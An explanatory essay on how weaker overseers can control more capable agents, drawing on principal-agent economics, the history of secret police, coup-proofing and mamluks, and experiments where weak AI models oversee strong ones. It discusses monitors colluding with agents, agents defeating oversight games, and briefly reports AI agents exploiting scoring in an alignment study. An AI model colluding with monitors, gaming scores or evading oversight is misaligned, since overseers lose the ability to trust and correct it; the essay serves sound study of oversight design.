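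These models assume that the agent weighs gains against losses, and experimenters have begun to test whether AI agents do. If an agent does, a monitor who helps it may be worth more to the overseer than one who threatens it. In *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents* (1989), the economist Hal Varian compared a monitor who makes the right action a dollar cheaper for the agent with one who makes the wrong action a dollar more expensive. Both widen the cost gap between the two actions by the same amount, but the first also makes the job more attractive, so the overseer can offer less pay.

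### When the monitor takes bribes

Condorcet's model assumes that jurors vote honestly, but a monitor may have reasons to report dishonestly. The economist Jean Tirole modeled this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, final version 1986). In his example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the factory owner sees only that the parts have arrived. A production engineer tests a sample and reports the number of faults.

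If the worker has no way to reward the engineer, the owner can pay the engineer a fixed salary, which gives him no reason to lie, and pay the worker according to the engineer's report. The owner is then as well informed as if he had tested the sample himself. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, they will choose whichever report brings them the most money in total and split it. Tirole concludes that the engineer is then useless and that the owner shouldn't hire him.

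The timing of the deal between the monitor and the agent matters. In the earlier example, an agent caught after a violation would lose the gain of 100 and pay a penalty of 400, so it will pay up to 500 for the monitor's silence. The monitor then earns more by reporting honestly if the overseer offers more than 500 for proof of the violation. With a penalty of 50, a reward just over 150 would be enough. Heavier penalties reduce the need for detection but increase the bribes agents will pay. An overseer who fines the agent and recovers the gain can use that money for most of the reward, but shutting down an AI agent raises no money.

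A deal that the agent and monitor make before the violation is harder to prevent. If the agent breaks the rule and the monitor says nothing, they have 100 to share. If the overseer offers 501 for a report, they can stage the violation, report it and split the 101 left after the penalty, which is slightly more. Tirole's result is so bleak because no reward makes honesty the best choice for the pair.

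The overseer therefore needs evidence from outside the pair. Tirole notes that the owner can pay the engineer according to some later sign of quality, such as customers' complaints. A second monitor would also help, and the deterrence condition then applies to the pair. If the pair would together lose 400 when caught, the second monitor has to catch 20% of their violations.

*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to agents who bribe the monitor not to investigate. In this version, the monitor investigates the agent's productivity, which the agent does not choose. It finds that the overseer can ignore these bribes if monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information.

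Many monitors also make bribery more expensive. If ten independent monitors can each earn 200 for proof of a violation, an agent noticed by three of them would have to pay more than 600 to avoid losing 500. At least three monitors will notice 62% of violations, far more than the 20% required for deterrence. But if the monitors negotiate as a group, the agent may need to pay only once.

Tirole thinks that most of the favours people exchange in real organisations do not involve money. As evidence he cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in two French state organisations usually sided with their workers and gave managers little reliable information. Long relationships make such favours easier to exchange, which may explain why organisations use outside auditors and move civil servants from post to post. Tirole also expects organisations to rely on impersonal rules, because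 monitors with little discretion have few favours to offer.

*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models governments that standardise the review of decisions made with AI. Standard rules make violations easier to detect, but they also make it easier for a later government with worse intentions to learn what the reviewers will approve. Once the rules deter blatant violations, making them more standard and easier to audit at the same time can increase the risk of abuse.

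### Agents who vouch for one another

Other agents are sometimes the best placed to monitor an agent. Varian's main example is the Grameen Bank of Bangladesh, which lent small sums to villagers in groups of about five. If one member failed to repay, the whole group could lose access to credit. The bank recovered 98% of its loans, compared with 30–40% for conventional lenders in the country. Those figures alone don't show how much of the difference came from mutual monitoring, so Varian modeled when borrowers would have reason to choose honest partners.

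Four sound borrowers are deciding whether to let a fifth, who will waste his loan, join their group. The bank will interview one member at random and lend $100 to each of the five if that person seems reliable, or to none otherwise. A sound project turns $100 into $150, so the four would earn $50 each without the fifth. He offers them his entire loan as a bribe, $25 each. There is a four-in-five chance that the interview won't expose him, so accepting is worth 0.8 × ($50 + $25) = $60 to each of them, and they take the bribe. They would refuse it only if their own projects turned $100 into more than $200.

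The bank can do better by lending to members one after another and stopping when somebody defaults. Each sound borrower then has a 50% chance of coming after the bad one and losing the loan. Accepting the bribe is now worth 0.8 × ($25 + 0.5 × $50) = $40, less than the $50 from refusing it. In general, sound borrowers refuse the bribe if a project returns more than 1 + 2/(n + 2) times the loan, where n is the number of sound borrowers. With four sound borrowers, a $100 loan must return more than about $133.

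The bank doesn't need to know more about the borrowers than they know about each other, but the borrowers need something to lose. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a similar arrangement for AI agents, in which whoever accepts a task deposits money and forfeits it if the work is bad.

Varian also considered agents who insure each other, which can hurt or help the overseer. If they share losses from outcomes that the overseer already uses to set their pay, they undo the incentives that pay was meant to create. But if they cover each other against bad luck that the overseer cannot observe, such as illness, they bear less risk and will work for less pay.

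### Formal and real authority

Honest monitors are of limited use to an overseer who has the right to decide but cannot tell a good proposal from a bad one. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Shareholders, for instance, have formal authority over a company's directors but often little real authority.

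In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent studies several possible projects and recommends his favourite. The overseer studies them too, and if she succeeds, she picks the project that suits her best. Otherwise she approves the agent's recommendation, because choosing another project blindly could turn out much worse. An overseer who understands 20% of proposals can therefore knowledgeably overrule at most 20% of them, and the agent has real authority over the other 80%.

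How much she loses from this depends on how closely their interests agree. Suppose her best project is worth 100 to her and the agent always knows which project he prefers. If his favourite is worth 90 to her on average, she gets 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 90 = 92. If it is worth only 30, she gets 44. If she understood 40% of proposals instead of 20%, these figures would rise to 94 and 58, so an overseer gains more from better understanding when her agent's aims differ more from her own.

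The model assumes that proposals she doesn't understand are good for her on average. If they are harmful on average, she should reject all of them. In the example she would then get only 20 and lose most of the benefit of having a more capable agent.

The share of proposals an overseer understands also depends on her workload. Aghion and Tirole show that an overseer with many agents has less time for each and loses real authority to them. They see an advantage in this, because an agent who expects to be overruled less often has more reason to study the projects carefully. For a weak overseer, the loss of control is presumably the greater concern. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that people who receive too many requests for approval may start approving them by habit, and recommends interrupting them only when uncertainty or the stakes are high.

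### Patrols and fire alarms

An overseer with little time must choose what to examine. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways the US Congress can supervise government agencies. In a police patrol, legislators themselves examine a sample of an agency's decisions. With a fire alarm, they give citizens and interest groups ways to complain, and look into the complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that fire alarms are more efficient, so a Congress that rarely patrols hasn't necessarily given up on oversight.

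Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year, 50 of which are violations, and an overseer can examine 200. If the overseer picks decisions at random, it will find one violation on average. If victims complain about 40% of violations and other people make 100 groundless complaints, the overseer can examine all 120 complaints and find 20 violations.

A fire alarm works only if somebody notices the harm and has a reason to report it. Patrols are better for violations that have no obvious victim, or whose harm is spread so thinly that nobody bothers to complain. When an alarm is raised, the overseer must still decide who is right, which is difficult if only the agency understands the matter. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a long disagreement on this point between scholars who regard delegation to experts as abdication and scholars who assume that oversight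 is enough to control them.

### What a chain of delegation loses

Layered delegation lets each overseer deal with a small capability gap, but every level can distort the instructions it receives. If each level preserves 95% of the original intent that reaches it, about 77% (0.95⁵) remains after five levels and about 60% after ten. To keep 95% over five levels, each would have to preserve about 99%.

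This calculation assumes that nobody corrects the mistakes. If each level corrected half of the mistakes made below it, five levels would preserve about 88%. However, a level can correct only the mistakes it can recognise.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how AI agents lose information when they delegate. A coordinating agent summarises the user's task and gives a second agent only part of the summary. The second agent then uses a tool under a credential that identifies the software but not the user. *Intelligent AI Delegation* adds that current agents tend to carry out any instruction that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass down the whole chain. It recommends that agents query ambiguous requests. At certain points in the chain, it would also require an agent either to accept full liability for everything done below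 it or to stop and get new authority from a person.

Reports sent back up the chain are no safer. If A relies on B's signed report about C, the signature proves that B wrote the report but not that it is true. B and C are in the same position as Tirole's engineer and worker.

### Authority that can only shrink

Several proposals from 2026 would limit the damage by controlling what each agent in a chain is allowed to do. Under all of them, an agent can pass on no more authority than it has. For example, an agent allowed only to read a company's files cannot give another agent permission to change them. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) gives a short proof that authority then cannot grow over the whole chain, because no step can add a permission.

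The rule suits weak overseers because enforcing it doesn't require understanding the agent's plans. A simple program can compare two lists of permissions, however capable the agents are. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the surrounding infrastructure works out each agent's permissions, so agents don't set their own. It also sets ceilings on chain length, irreversible effects, computing costs and the like, and these ceilings can only fall from one level to the next. *AgentCap* (2026) rejects a request for wider authority as malformed, and checks every link in the chain before accepting an agent's credentials. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, argues for such outside controls on the ground that a compromised or drifting agent cannot be the only authority over its own limits.

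An agent with $100 left to spend could authorize three others to spend $50 each. No single grant would exceed its limit, but the total would. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore requires that the total stay within what the first agent has left. It also notes that someone must define what counts as narrower authority. Withdrawing permission from an agent that is temporarily offline may take time, so the paper says risky permissions should expire quickly. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the authority an agent has received from the part it may use at the moment, so an overseer could restrict agents further down the chain without first cancelling their credentials.

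These rules limit what an agent can do but don't make it use its authority well. An agent with permission to send email can still send a misleading message, and a series of permitted actions can add up to something nobody would have approved. The evidence for the rules is also thin so far. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes the agreement on them as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

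### Who guards the guardians?

Someone at the top still has to make sure the monitors do their job, however long the chain is, because appointing monitors for the monitors just moves the problem up a level.

As a partial solution, the overseer can plant violations and see whether the monitor reports them. Even an overseer that could never find a hidden violation can do this, because it only has to create one. If one case in 20 is a test and looking carefully costs the monitor 10 per case, a penalty of more than 200 for missing a test makes careful work worthwhile. However, the tests have to look like real cases, or the monitor will be careful only when it recognises a test, and somebody still has to run them honestly.

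The economist Leonid Hurwicz devoted his 2007 Nobel lecture to who guards the guardians. He argued that the series of guardians can end with people who are willing to enforce the rules because of their own ethical standards, provided they have the means to intervene. They don't have to be the most capable people in the system, but rewards and penalties cannot be their only reason for acting, because someone else would then have to administer the rewards and penalties.

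## The historical record of rulers, guards and secret police

Rulers have often set their guards and secret police to watch one another, and few have trusted their lives to a guard's conscience. This has kept many of them in power, but it has also left them with poor information and weak armies, and has sometimes led to the coup they were trying to prevent.

### The coercive dilemma

A ruler enforces commands through coercive institutions, meaning the armed forces, police and intelligence services. In *Dictators and their Secret Police*, Greitens asks why dictators organise these institutions so differently. Her answer starts from two dangers, a coup by regime insiders and a popular revolt. Protecting against one makes it harder to protect against the other, which she calls the coercive dilemma.

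Greitens argues that dictators design their security services around whichever danger worries them most when they take power. A dictator who fears a coup wants fragmented services, with overlapping duties and nobody to coordinate them, so that no one agency can seize power. He also wants them to be socially exclusive, with recruits from his own region, ethnic group or other narrow circle. A dictator who fears an uprising needs a unitary service that can combine everything its officers hear, and an inclusive one with contacts throughout society.

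Greitens tested this on Taiwan under Chiang Kai-shek and his son, the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos, and South Korea under Park Chung-hee and then Chun Doo-hwan. All were anticommunist regimes during the Cold War, which makes it harder to attribute their differences to ideology. She compared the countries with one another and each country with itself over time, using archives where she could. She measured violence by how many people the state killed and arrested, where it did so, and whether it targeted individuals or whole groups. She added shorter studies of Iraq, East Germany and Chile.

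| Regime | Main security services | State violence |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | One coordinating bureau from 1955 | Fell during the 1950s |
| Philippines under Marcos | Five bodies, no coordinator | Rose |
| South Korea under Park | Four bodies, no coordinator | Higher than under Chun |
| South Korea under Chun | One lead agency | Lower than under Park |
| Chile, 1973–77 | A secret police, three armed services and the national police, no coordinator | High |
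| Chile, 1977–90 | One lead agency | Lower |

The dictators who most feared their own people therefore tended to use less violence against them. This reverses the usual expectation that repression rises with opposition. The Gwangju massacre of May 1980, when troops killed large numbers of protesters while Chun was taking power, fits the pattern badly. Greitens does expect most dictatorships to begin with a burst of arrests and purges, but it is generous to the theory to make an exception for the bloodiest event of the period.

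Park's death shows that fragmentation doesn't always protect a ruler from his own services either. In October 1979 the head of his central intelligence agency shot him at dinner. The intelligence chief also shot the head of the presidential security service, a rival he had been quarrelling with over how to handle protests. Chun, who ran a third agency, led the investigation and used it to take over the army.

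### Why rival services learn less

Fragmentation damages intelligence partly because nobody sees all of the evidence. Suppose a plot leaves three clues, each clue reaches one of four agencies at random, and an analyst needs all three to recognise the plot. A single service would always recognise it, but four agencies that share nothing would do so only when all three clues reach the same agency, which happens one time in sixteen. A coalition of monitors is useful only if somebody combines their reports, and a dictator who fears his own spies may not want anyone else to be able to do that.

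Rival agencies compete for the ruler's favour, so they give him inaccurate information, keep things from one another, and spend their time informing on each other instead of watching the public, according to Joseph Wright's summary of Greitens's argument in his review in Feaver, Brooks and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26* (2019). Exclusive recruitment makes this worse, because officers from one group find it hard to learn what is happening in other groups.

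An agency that cannot tell which people are dangerous has to threaten or hurt many who are not. Greitens's chapter *A theory of coercive institutions and state violence* (2016) separates this effect from a second one. Competing agents may use violence to impress the ruler and have few social ties to the victims. Both effects can create new enemies. Risa Brooks, another of the reviewers, gives the example of the Syrian city of Daraa in 2011, where security forces brutalised several teenagers over mild graffiti and so helped start a mass uprising that nobody had foreseen.

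A ruler may never discover that he has prepared for the wrong danger. Greitens points out that services designed to catch plotters mostly report plots, which confirms the ruler's belief that he should fear plots. She expects unitary services to be better at noticing that the danger has changed. An overseer whose monitors mainly watch each other could make the same mistake.

The reviewers in the roundtable found the theory persuasive but questioned how well the cases support it. Brooks noted that Hosni Mubarak prevented coups in Egypt for three decades through a bargain with the military, without fragmenting his security services, and that some communist governments in Eastern Europe relied on party officials to monitor a unified force. Such a ruler may feel safe from coups because his arrangements work, and a researcher would then record him as having faced little threat. Greitens replied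 that bargains and party control usually accompany fragmentation rather than replace it, though she conceded that the international data needed to test this did not exist.

Wright's objections were more damaging. He argued that Greitens interpreted similar evidence inconsistently, treating the hiring of more staff as a sign of exclusivity in the Philippines but of inclusivity in South Korea. He also noted that all the regimes she studied except Iraq's ended peacefully and gave way to fairly stable democracies. Only about a quarter of the dictatorships since 1946 ended that way. The link between fragmentation and poor intelligence seems the safest part of the theory, because its mechanism would operate in almost any organisation.

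### What it costs to watch people

Dictatorships have differed widely in how many people they employ to watch the rest. Greitens calculates that East Germany had one member of its security service, the Stasi, for every 67 inhabitants, counting informants. The Soviet security service had one member for every 5,830.

Some of this difference comes from who is counted. Greitens separates informants from officers only for East Germany and North Korea, and without informants the East German figure falls to one in 166. That is still 35 times the Soviet rate. Wright noted that Greitens gives no sources for these calculations, so they are better evidence of very wide variation than of any one country's exact rate.

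Taiwan, where violence fell, had one security employee for every 132 people, compared with one for every 1,120 in the Philippines, where it rose. A state may be able to either pay for many watchers or employ fewer and frighten people more. But the Gestapo, the secret police of Nazi Germany, had only about one officer for every 2,000 people, and it did not rely on fear alone. The historian Robert Gellately found in *The Gestapo and German Society* (1990) that it depended heavily on ordinary Germans who denounced their neighbours. These denunciations were a fire alarm in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, and they shared the weakness of other fire alarms, since many people used them to settle private quarrels.

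### Counterbalancing

Coup-proofing means arranging armed and intelligence bodies so that none can easily seize power. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes how it worked in Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia. Rulers there gave sensitive posts to relatives and members of their own communities, built a second army alongside the regular one, and ran several security agencies that watched the officers and one another. The second army was often the better one. *The Shield & Sword of the State* (Choulis, 2021) cites Quinlivan's observation that Saddam Hussein's Republican Guard had better equipment than the ordinary Iraqi military.

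Quinlivan's three regimes had all lasted a long time, but a study of survivors can't establish that coup-proofing saved them. A second army can also become a threat itself. In 1984, while President Hafez al-Assad of Syria was recovering from a serious illness, his brother Rifaat used the force meant to protect the regime to try to seize power. Hafez faced him down and sent him abroad.

Erica De Bruin collected evidence on both rulers who fell and rulers who survived. She studied counterbalancing, a form of coup-proofing in which a ruler uses presidential guards, militarised police or other armed bodies to check the regular military. In *6+1 Questions* (2021), an interview about her book on the subject, she describes a dataset covering security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, drawn from more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources.

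Counterbalancing made coups less likely to succeed. *Preventing Coups d’état* (De Bruin, 2018) combined statistics with sixteen case studies to find out why. Plotters may find it harder to coordinate several separate forces, but De Bruin found more support for another explanation, that some soldiers have a reason to resist. Members of a presidential guard, for instance, can expect to lose their privileges if the regular army takes over.

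But counterbalancing did not make coup attempts rarer, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. Regular officers resent a rival that takes their money and influence, and may act before the new force is ready. Choulis gives the example of Ghana, where soldiers overthrew President Kwame Nkrumah in 1966 after he tried to set up his own armed units.

Whether a ruler gains overall depends on the sizes of the two effects. *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's book in The Strategy Bridge, notes that nearly half of all coup attempts succeed. To illustrate with otherwise invented numbers, suppose that half of attempts succeed and a ruler faces a 4% chance of an attempt each year. His yearly risk of losing power in a coup is then 2%. A new guard cuts the success rate to a quarter but doubles the chance of an attempt in its first year.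 His risk stays at 2% that year and drops to 1% afterwards if attempts return to their old rate, so he benefits only if he keeps power through the first year.

A coup can do great harm even if it fails. De Bruin found that coup attempts are more likely to turn into civil war in countries with several armed forces, presumably because each side has an army. According to figures Choulis cites, fifty coups between 1961 and 2000 caused more than 25 battle deaths each, and nine caused more than 1,000.

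Choulis found that autocracies with a secret police had fewer coup attempts, which he attributes to spies who find and punish plotters while they are still making plans. His results suggest that rival armies cannot do this. A presidential guard, for example, usually becomes useful only once fighting starts. Secret police improve an overseer's ability to detect threats, while a rival army improves enforcement, so a finding about one does not carry over to the other.

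Rulers choose when to take such measures, which can bias all these results. Guards created by frightened rulers will look more provocative than they are, because coup attempts may follow from a danger that already existed, while guards created by secure rulers will look more effective than they are. In support of the second possibility, Wright cites research by Jun Koga Sudduth finding that dictators are more likely to reorganise their forces when the risk of a coup is low, since a threatened ruler dare not provoke his officers.

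Marcos is a disputed example. The main evidence that he feared a coup is a diary entry from April 1972, but Wright argues that Marcos had begun reorganising his services before then, in which case the fear may have followed the reorganisation. Greitens answered that Marcos was still an elected president in the 1960s and had fewer means of coup-proofing than he did later under martial law. She also noted that both she and Sudduth expect dictators to act in their first three years, when they are strongest. Rulers do not create presidential guards at random, so the question of cause and effect is likely to stay open.

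### The cost to the army

Precautions against a coup often make an army worse at fighting. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) compares North with South Vietnam, and Iran with Iraq during their war of 1980–88. Rulers who feared their officers promoted them for loyalty, limited realistic training, kept decisions at the top, and discouraged commanders from talking to one another. All four practices make both coups and attacks difficult to organise.

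Iraq is the most useful of Talmadge's cases because the ruler and the enemy stayed the same while the precautions against a coup changed. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, Saddam Hussein let competent officers rise and let selected units, above all the Republican Guard, train seriously. Those units retook the peninsula in less than two days in April 1988. Iraq also had more equipment and a tiring enemy by then, so the reforms don't fully explain the victory. But they fit the guardianship dilemma, because Saddam let his army become effective only when losing the war seemed more dangerous than a coup.

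In Zaire, Mobutu Sese Seko never had to make that choice. His forces were fragmented and badly trained, and no coup removed him in more than thirty years. Wright points out that foreign powers repeatedly saved him from armed rebellions his own troops could not defeat. When those powers stopped helping in the 1990s, his soldiers fled and the regime collapsed.

### The slave soldiers who took over Egypt

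Medieval Muslim rulers tried to secure loyalty by buying soldiers who had nobody else to be loyal to. Traders brought boys, many of them Kipchak Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, to Egypt and Syria for sale. Their masters converted them to Islam, trained them for years as cavalry, and then usually freed them. These soldiers, called mamluks, had no family in the country and owed their whole careers to the man who had bought them.

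Al-Salih Ayyub, who became sultan of Egypt in 1240, relied on mamluks more than his predecessors had. Most of his other troops had deserted him during an earlier struggle for power, but his mamluks had stayed. He formed the best of them into a regiment of perhaps a thousand men, the Bahriyya, and quartered them on an island in the Nile beside Cairo. They gave him no serious trouble for the rest of his life.

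In June 1249 a crusading army under Louis IX of France captured the port of Damietta. Al-Salih died that November as the crusaders prepared to march on Cairo. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, herself a former slave, hid his death with the help of a few officials. Orders continued to appear over his signature while messengers fetched his son Turanshah from what is now south-eastern Turkey. In February 1250 the Bahriyya destroyed the crusaders' advance guard in the streets of Mansura, and in April the Egyptians captured Louis and most of his army.

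Turanshah had brought his own followers, and he began giving them posts that his father's officers held or expected. Chroniclers report that when drunk he would slice the tops off candles and say he would do the same to the Bahriyya. On 2 May, less than a month after the victory, a group of Bahri officers attacked him in his camp. He fled to a wooden tower, but they set fire to it and killed him at the edge of the Nile. Jean de Joinville, a French knight held prisoner on a galley nearby, described the killing in his memoirs.

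The officers put Shajar al-Durr on the throne and, after about three months, replaced her with a mamluk commander named Aybak, who married her. Mamluks governed Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

Al-Salih's method had worked for him, but the Bahriyya were loyal to the man who had raised them, and he could not pass that loyalty on to his son. The officers could also see that they were about to lose their positions, so the uncertainty that keeps supporters loyal in selectorate theory no longer restrained them. The crusaders, who had given everyone in the Egyptian army a reason to stand together, were now prisoners. McMahon and Slantchev's model would predict trouble at about this point.

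Turanshah's new followers were starting to form a counterweight to the Bahriyya, but they provoked the regiment before they were strong enough to stop it. De Bruin found the same danger in modern states. We can't tell from a single case which of these causes mattered most, and other slave soldiers behaved differently. The Ottoman janissaries, whom the state took as boys from Christian families, killed a sultan in 1622 but left his dynasty in place.

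Mamluk sultans then faced the same threat that mamluks had posed to their masters. In 1260, Baybars, who had taken part in the attack on Turanshah, helped murder the mamluk sultan Qutuz shortly after the two had defeated a Mongol army together, and became sultan himself.

### Coalitions of ordinary people

Some of the best evidence that weaker people can restrain stronger ones comes from societies with no real rulers. Chimpanzees and gorillas have clear hierarchies, as do kingdoms and states, but in many communities of a few dozen to a few hundred people, the adult men live roughly as political equals. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm tried to explain this in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, Barclay and colleagues, 1993).

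Earlier explanations of equality had mostly relied on circumstances. Nomads, for example, cannot carry much property, so none of them gets very rich. Boehm objected that equality also appears among settled farmers and herders, to whom many of these explanations do not apply. He surveyed descriptions of 48 small societies from around the world, looking for deliberate actions people took to restrain their leaders. He concluded that these societies still had a hierarchy, but an inverted one, in which the followers jointly dominated anyone who tried to dominate them.

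Their methods ranged from criticism and ridicule to disobedience, desertion and, as a last resort, killing. Among the !Kung of southern Africa, followers hold back any man who tries to rise above the rest, and a community may execute an extremely aggressive man. In South America, a Yaruro chief was killed for making private deals with outsiders, which any principal would also consider an offence.

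Boehm notes that a whole community can readily kill its leader where he has no bodyguards or loyal police and the society does not feud. Where families avenge their dead, an execution may start a feud unless the leader's own clan carries it out. Once a bully has even a few armed supporters, the community can no longer control him this way, so everyone has an interest in acting early.

Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, dispute the view that people in egalitarian societies are committed to equality. They find that supposedly egalitarian societies are often unequal in seven areas, including leadership, gender, land and number of children. They also argue that people in these societies level others mainly out of self-interest, each to protect his own food, status and freedom. This weakens the case for a shared egalitarian ethic more than the case for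 a coalition. If anything, it is encouraging for institutional design, because an arrangement that works among selfish people requires less of its members.

Boehm's evidence leaves unclear how much followers' control depends on coalitions. He cites James Woodburn's research on the Hadza of Tanzania, among whom a single man can kill an overbearing one by stealth and at little risk, so individuals can deter each other without a coalition. Boehm's survey also can't give a failure rate, because societies where followers lost control for good may have become chiefdoms and so dropped out of the category he was studying.

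In both versions, the weak can restrain the strong because the difference between them is small. The best hunter in a band still has to sleep, and a much worse hunter can kill him with a poisoned arrow. The Bahriyya and the Stasi had far greater advantages in training, weapons or information, but their members thought at about the same speed as their masters, wanted things their masters understood, and could not make copies of themselves. Many people in history have governed better soldiers or better-informed spies, but none have governed subordinates much more intelligent than any human.

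## Experiments in which weaker models oversee stronger ones

Researchers can study badly outmatched overseers by using a weak AI model in place of the human overseer and a strong one as the agent. The gap in capability between the two models can be much wider than the gap between a king and his generals. The experimenters know the correct answers, so they can count the overseer's mistakes.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

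An overseer can try to shape an agent during training instead of checking its work afterwards. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a strong model can become better than the weak one that teaches it. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it answer new questions, and then trained a much larger model on those answers, mistakes included. They also trained the large model on the correct answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher. From these scores they calculated how much of the performance gap the weak teaching had recovered:

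share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (perfectly taught student's score − teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60%, its student 70% and a perfectly taught student 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the perfectly taught student. A student that reproduced its teacher's mistakes would recover none of it.

On language tasks, GPT-4 usually recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was only about as capable as GPT-2, a model four years older. The share rose to nearly 80% when the training also encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own answers. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to how companies train chatbots. Burns and colleagues warned that GPT-4 had an advantage because its training data already included a great deal of text by people who perform these tasks well.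 Superhuman abilities might be harder to bring out, and a superhuman model might be better at imitating its human teachers' mistakes.

Later experiments suggest that the student gains most when it and its teacher know different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure with 12 pairs of smaller models on 15 tasks. On average, the students scored 75.1% before training and 82.5% afterwards, although their teachers scored only 79.2%. A perfectly taught student would have scored 86.3%, so the weak teaching recovered about 46% of the gap between the teachers' score and that ceiling. Gains were largest where the two models made different mistakes. However, the teachers had already trained on the tasks and so started out better at them than their students, an advantage that a human overseer of a superhuman agent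 would not have.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a theoretical paper from 2025, derives limits on the student's errors and traces them mainly to the quality of the teacher and the training objective. It also warns that a student trained for too long starts to learn the teacher's mistakes.

By 2026, AI agents were doing some of this research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days improving the best earlier methods on a pair of small models and recovered 23% of the gap. Copies of Claude, the company's AI model, then worked on the problem for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain disappeared in production. Anthropic also found that the agents had exploited the scoring in ways it had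 not anticipated, so their work needed oversight too.

Weak-to-strong training is most promising for an agent that has the right abilities and only needs direction toward the right task. It offers less protection against an agent whose aims differ from its teacher's, because such an agent might learn what the teacher rewards and do it only during training.

### Weak judges of debates

In debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. The idea is that a judge who cannot answer a question alone may still be able to tell which model has the better argument. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. They compared it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it, and with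 a judge who answers alone.

Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies on all the tasks. Consultancy is a weak baseline, since the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Debate helped more than having the judge answer alone when the debaters had read an article that the judge had not seen, but it was no better than letting the judge read the article. When the debaters and the judge had the same information and differed only in ability, debate improved little or not at all on the judge answering alone.

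When the consultant could choose which answer to defend, judges believed it as often when it was wrong as when it was right. They were much better at rejecting the wrong answer in debate, where a second model argued against it. Kenton and colleagues did not train any debaters, and they suspected that the judges had little practice at judging because companies mostly train models to answer questions directly.

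In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) returned to the harder case, in which the judge sees everything the debaters see. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a second copy of it acted as a critic by agreeing or disagreeing, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. With three of the five pairs of models they tried, adding the critic improved the judging by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, on a score that weights right and wrong solutions equally. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. With the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

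In those two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critic. In the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, one of these judges had checked the solution itself 67–82% of the time without a critic and 16–31% with one. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, such a judge keeps formal authority but gives real authority to the critic.

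A single critique helped as much as a longer exchange, so the method requires few resources. With only five pairs, however, it is hard to be sure why three benefited and the other two did not. Those three were also the most capable pairs, so general ability may explain part of the result.

Very weak judges may do better when the strong models cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, another paper from 2026, had two strong models work through their disagreement step by step instead of competing. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average and worsened those of the two stronger tiers by about 3%. These figures cover only one of the two pairs of strong models tested, because judges of different ability did about equally well with the other pair. A weak judge may well find an agreed explanation easier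 to follow, but it has little protection if both models agree on something false.

### Rating overseers and agents

Most debate experiments compare a few judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, wanted to know how an overseer's chance of success changes as the capability gap grows. They had many models play four games against one another, with each model sometimes playing the overseer and sometimes an agent trying to defeat oversight. They then gave every model two ratings per game, one for each role, on the Elo scale used in chess:

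overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((agent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400)).

The overseer has a 50% chance if its rating equals the agent's, 24% if the agent is 200 points ahead, and 9% if the agent is 400 points ahead.

Engels and colleagues measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A 400-point gap means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

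They expected a model below some threshold of general ability to be unable to play a game at all. Above that threshold, they expected skill to rise linearly with general ability, then level off once the model had learned everything useful about the game. They first tested this on a counting game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and the first to say 21 wins. A player who says 16 can always say 21 on their next turn, and by the same reasoning a player who says 1, 6 or 11 can also force a win. Once a model has worked this out, more general ability doesn't improve its play. The models' skill ratings roughly followed the expected pattern.

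When performance on a task stops improving beyond a low level of ability, a weak overseer benefits because being more capable no longer helps the agent. On other tasks, the outcome depends on whether the overseer or the agent gains more from extra ability, which varied across the four oversight games.

In one experiment, the overseers were the villagers in Mafia, a party game in which five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them through discussion and votes. Both sides played better as their general ability increased, but the villagers improved faster.

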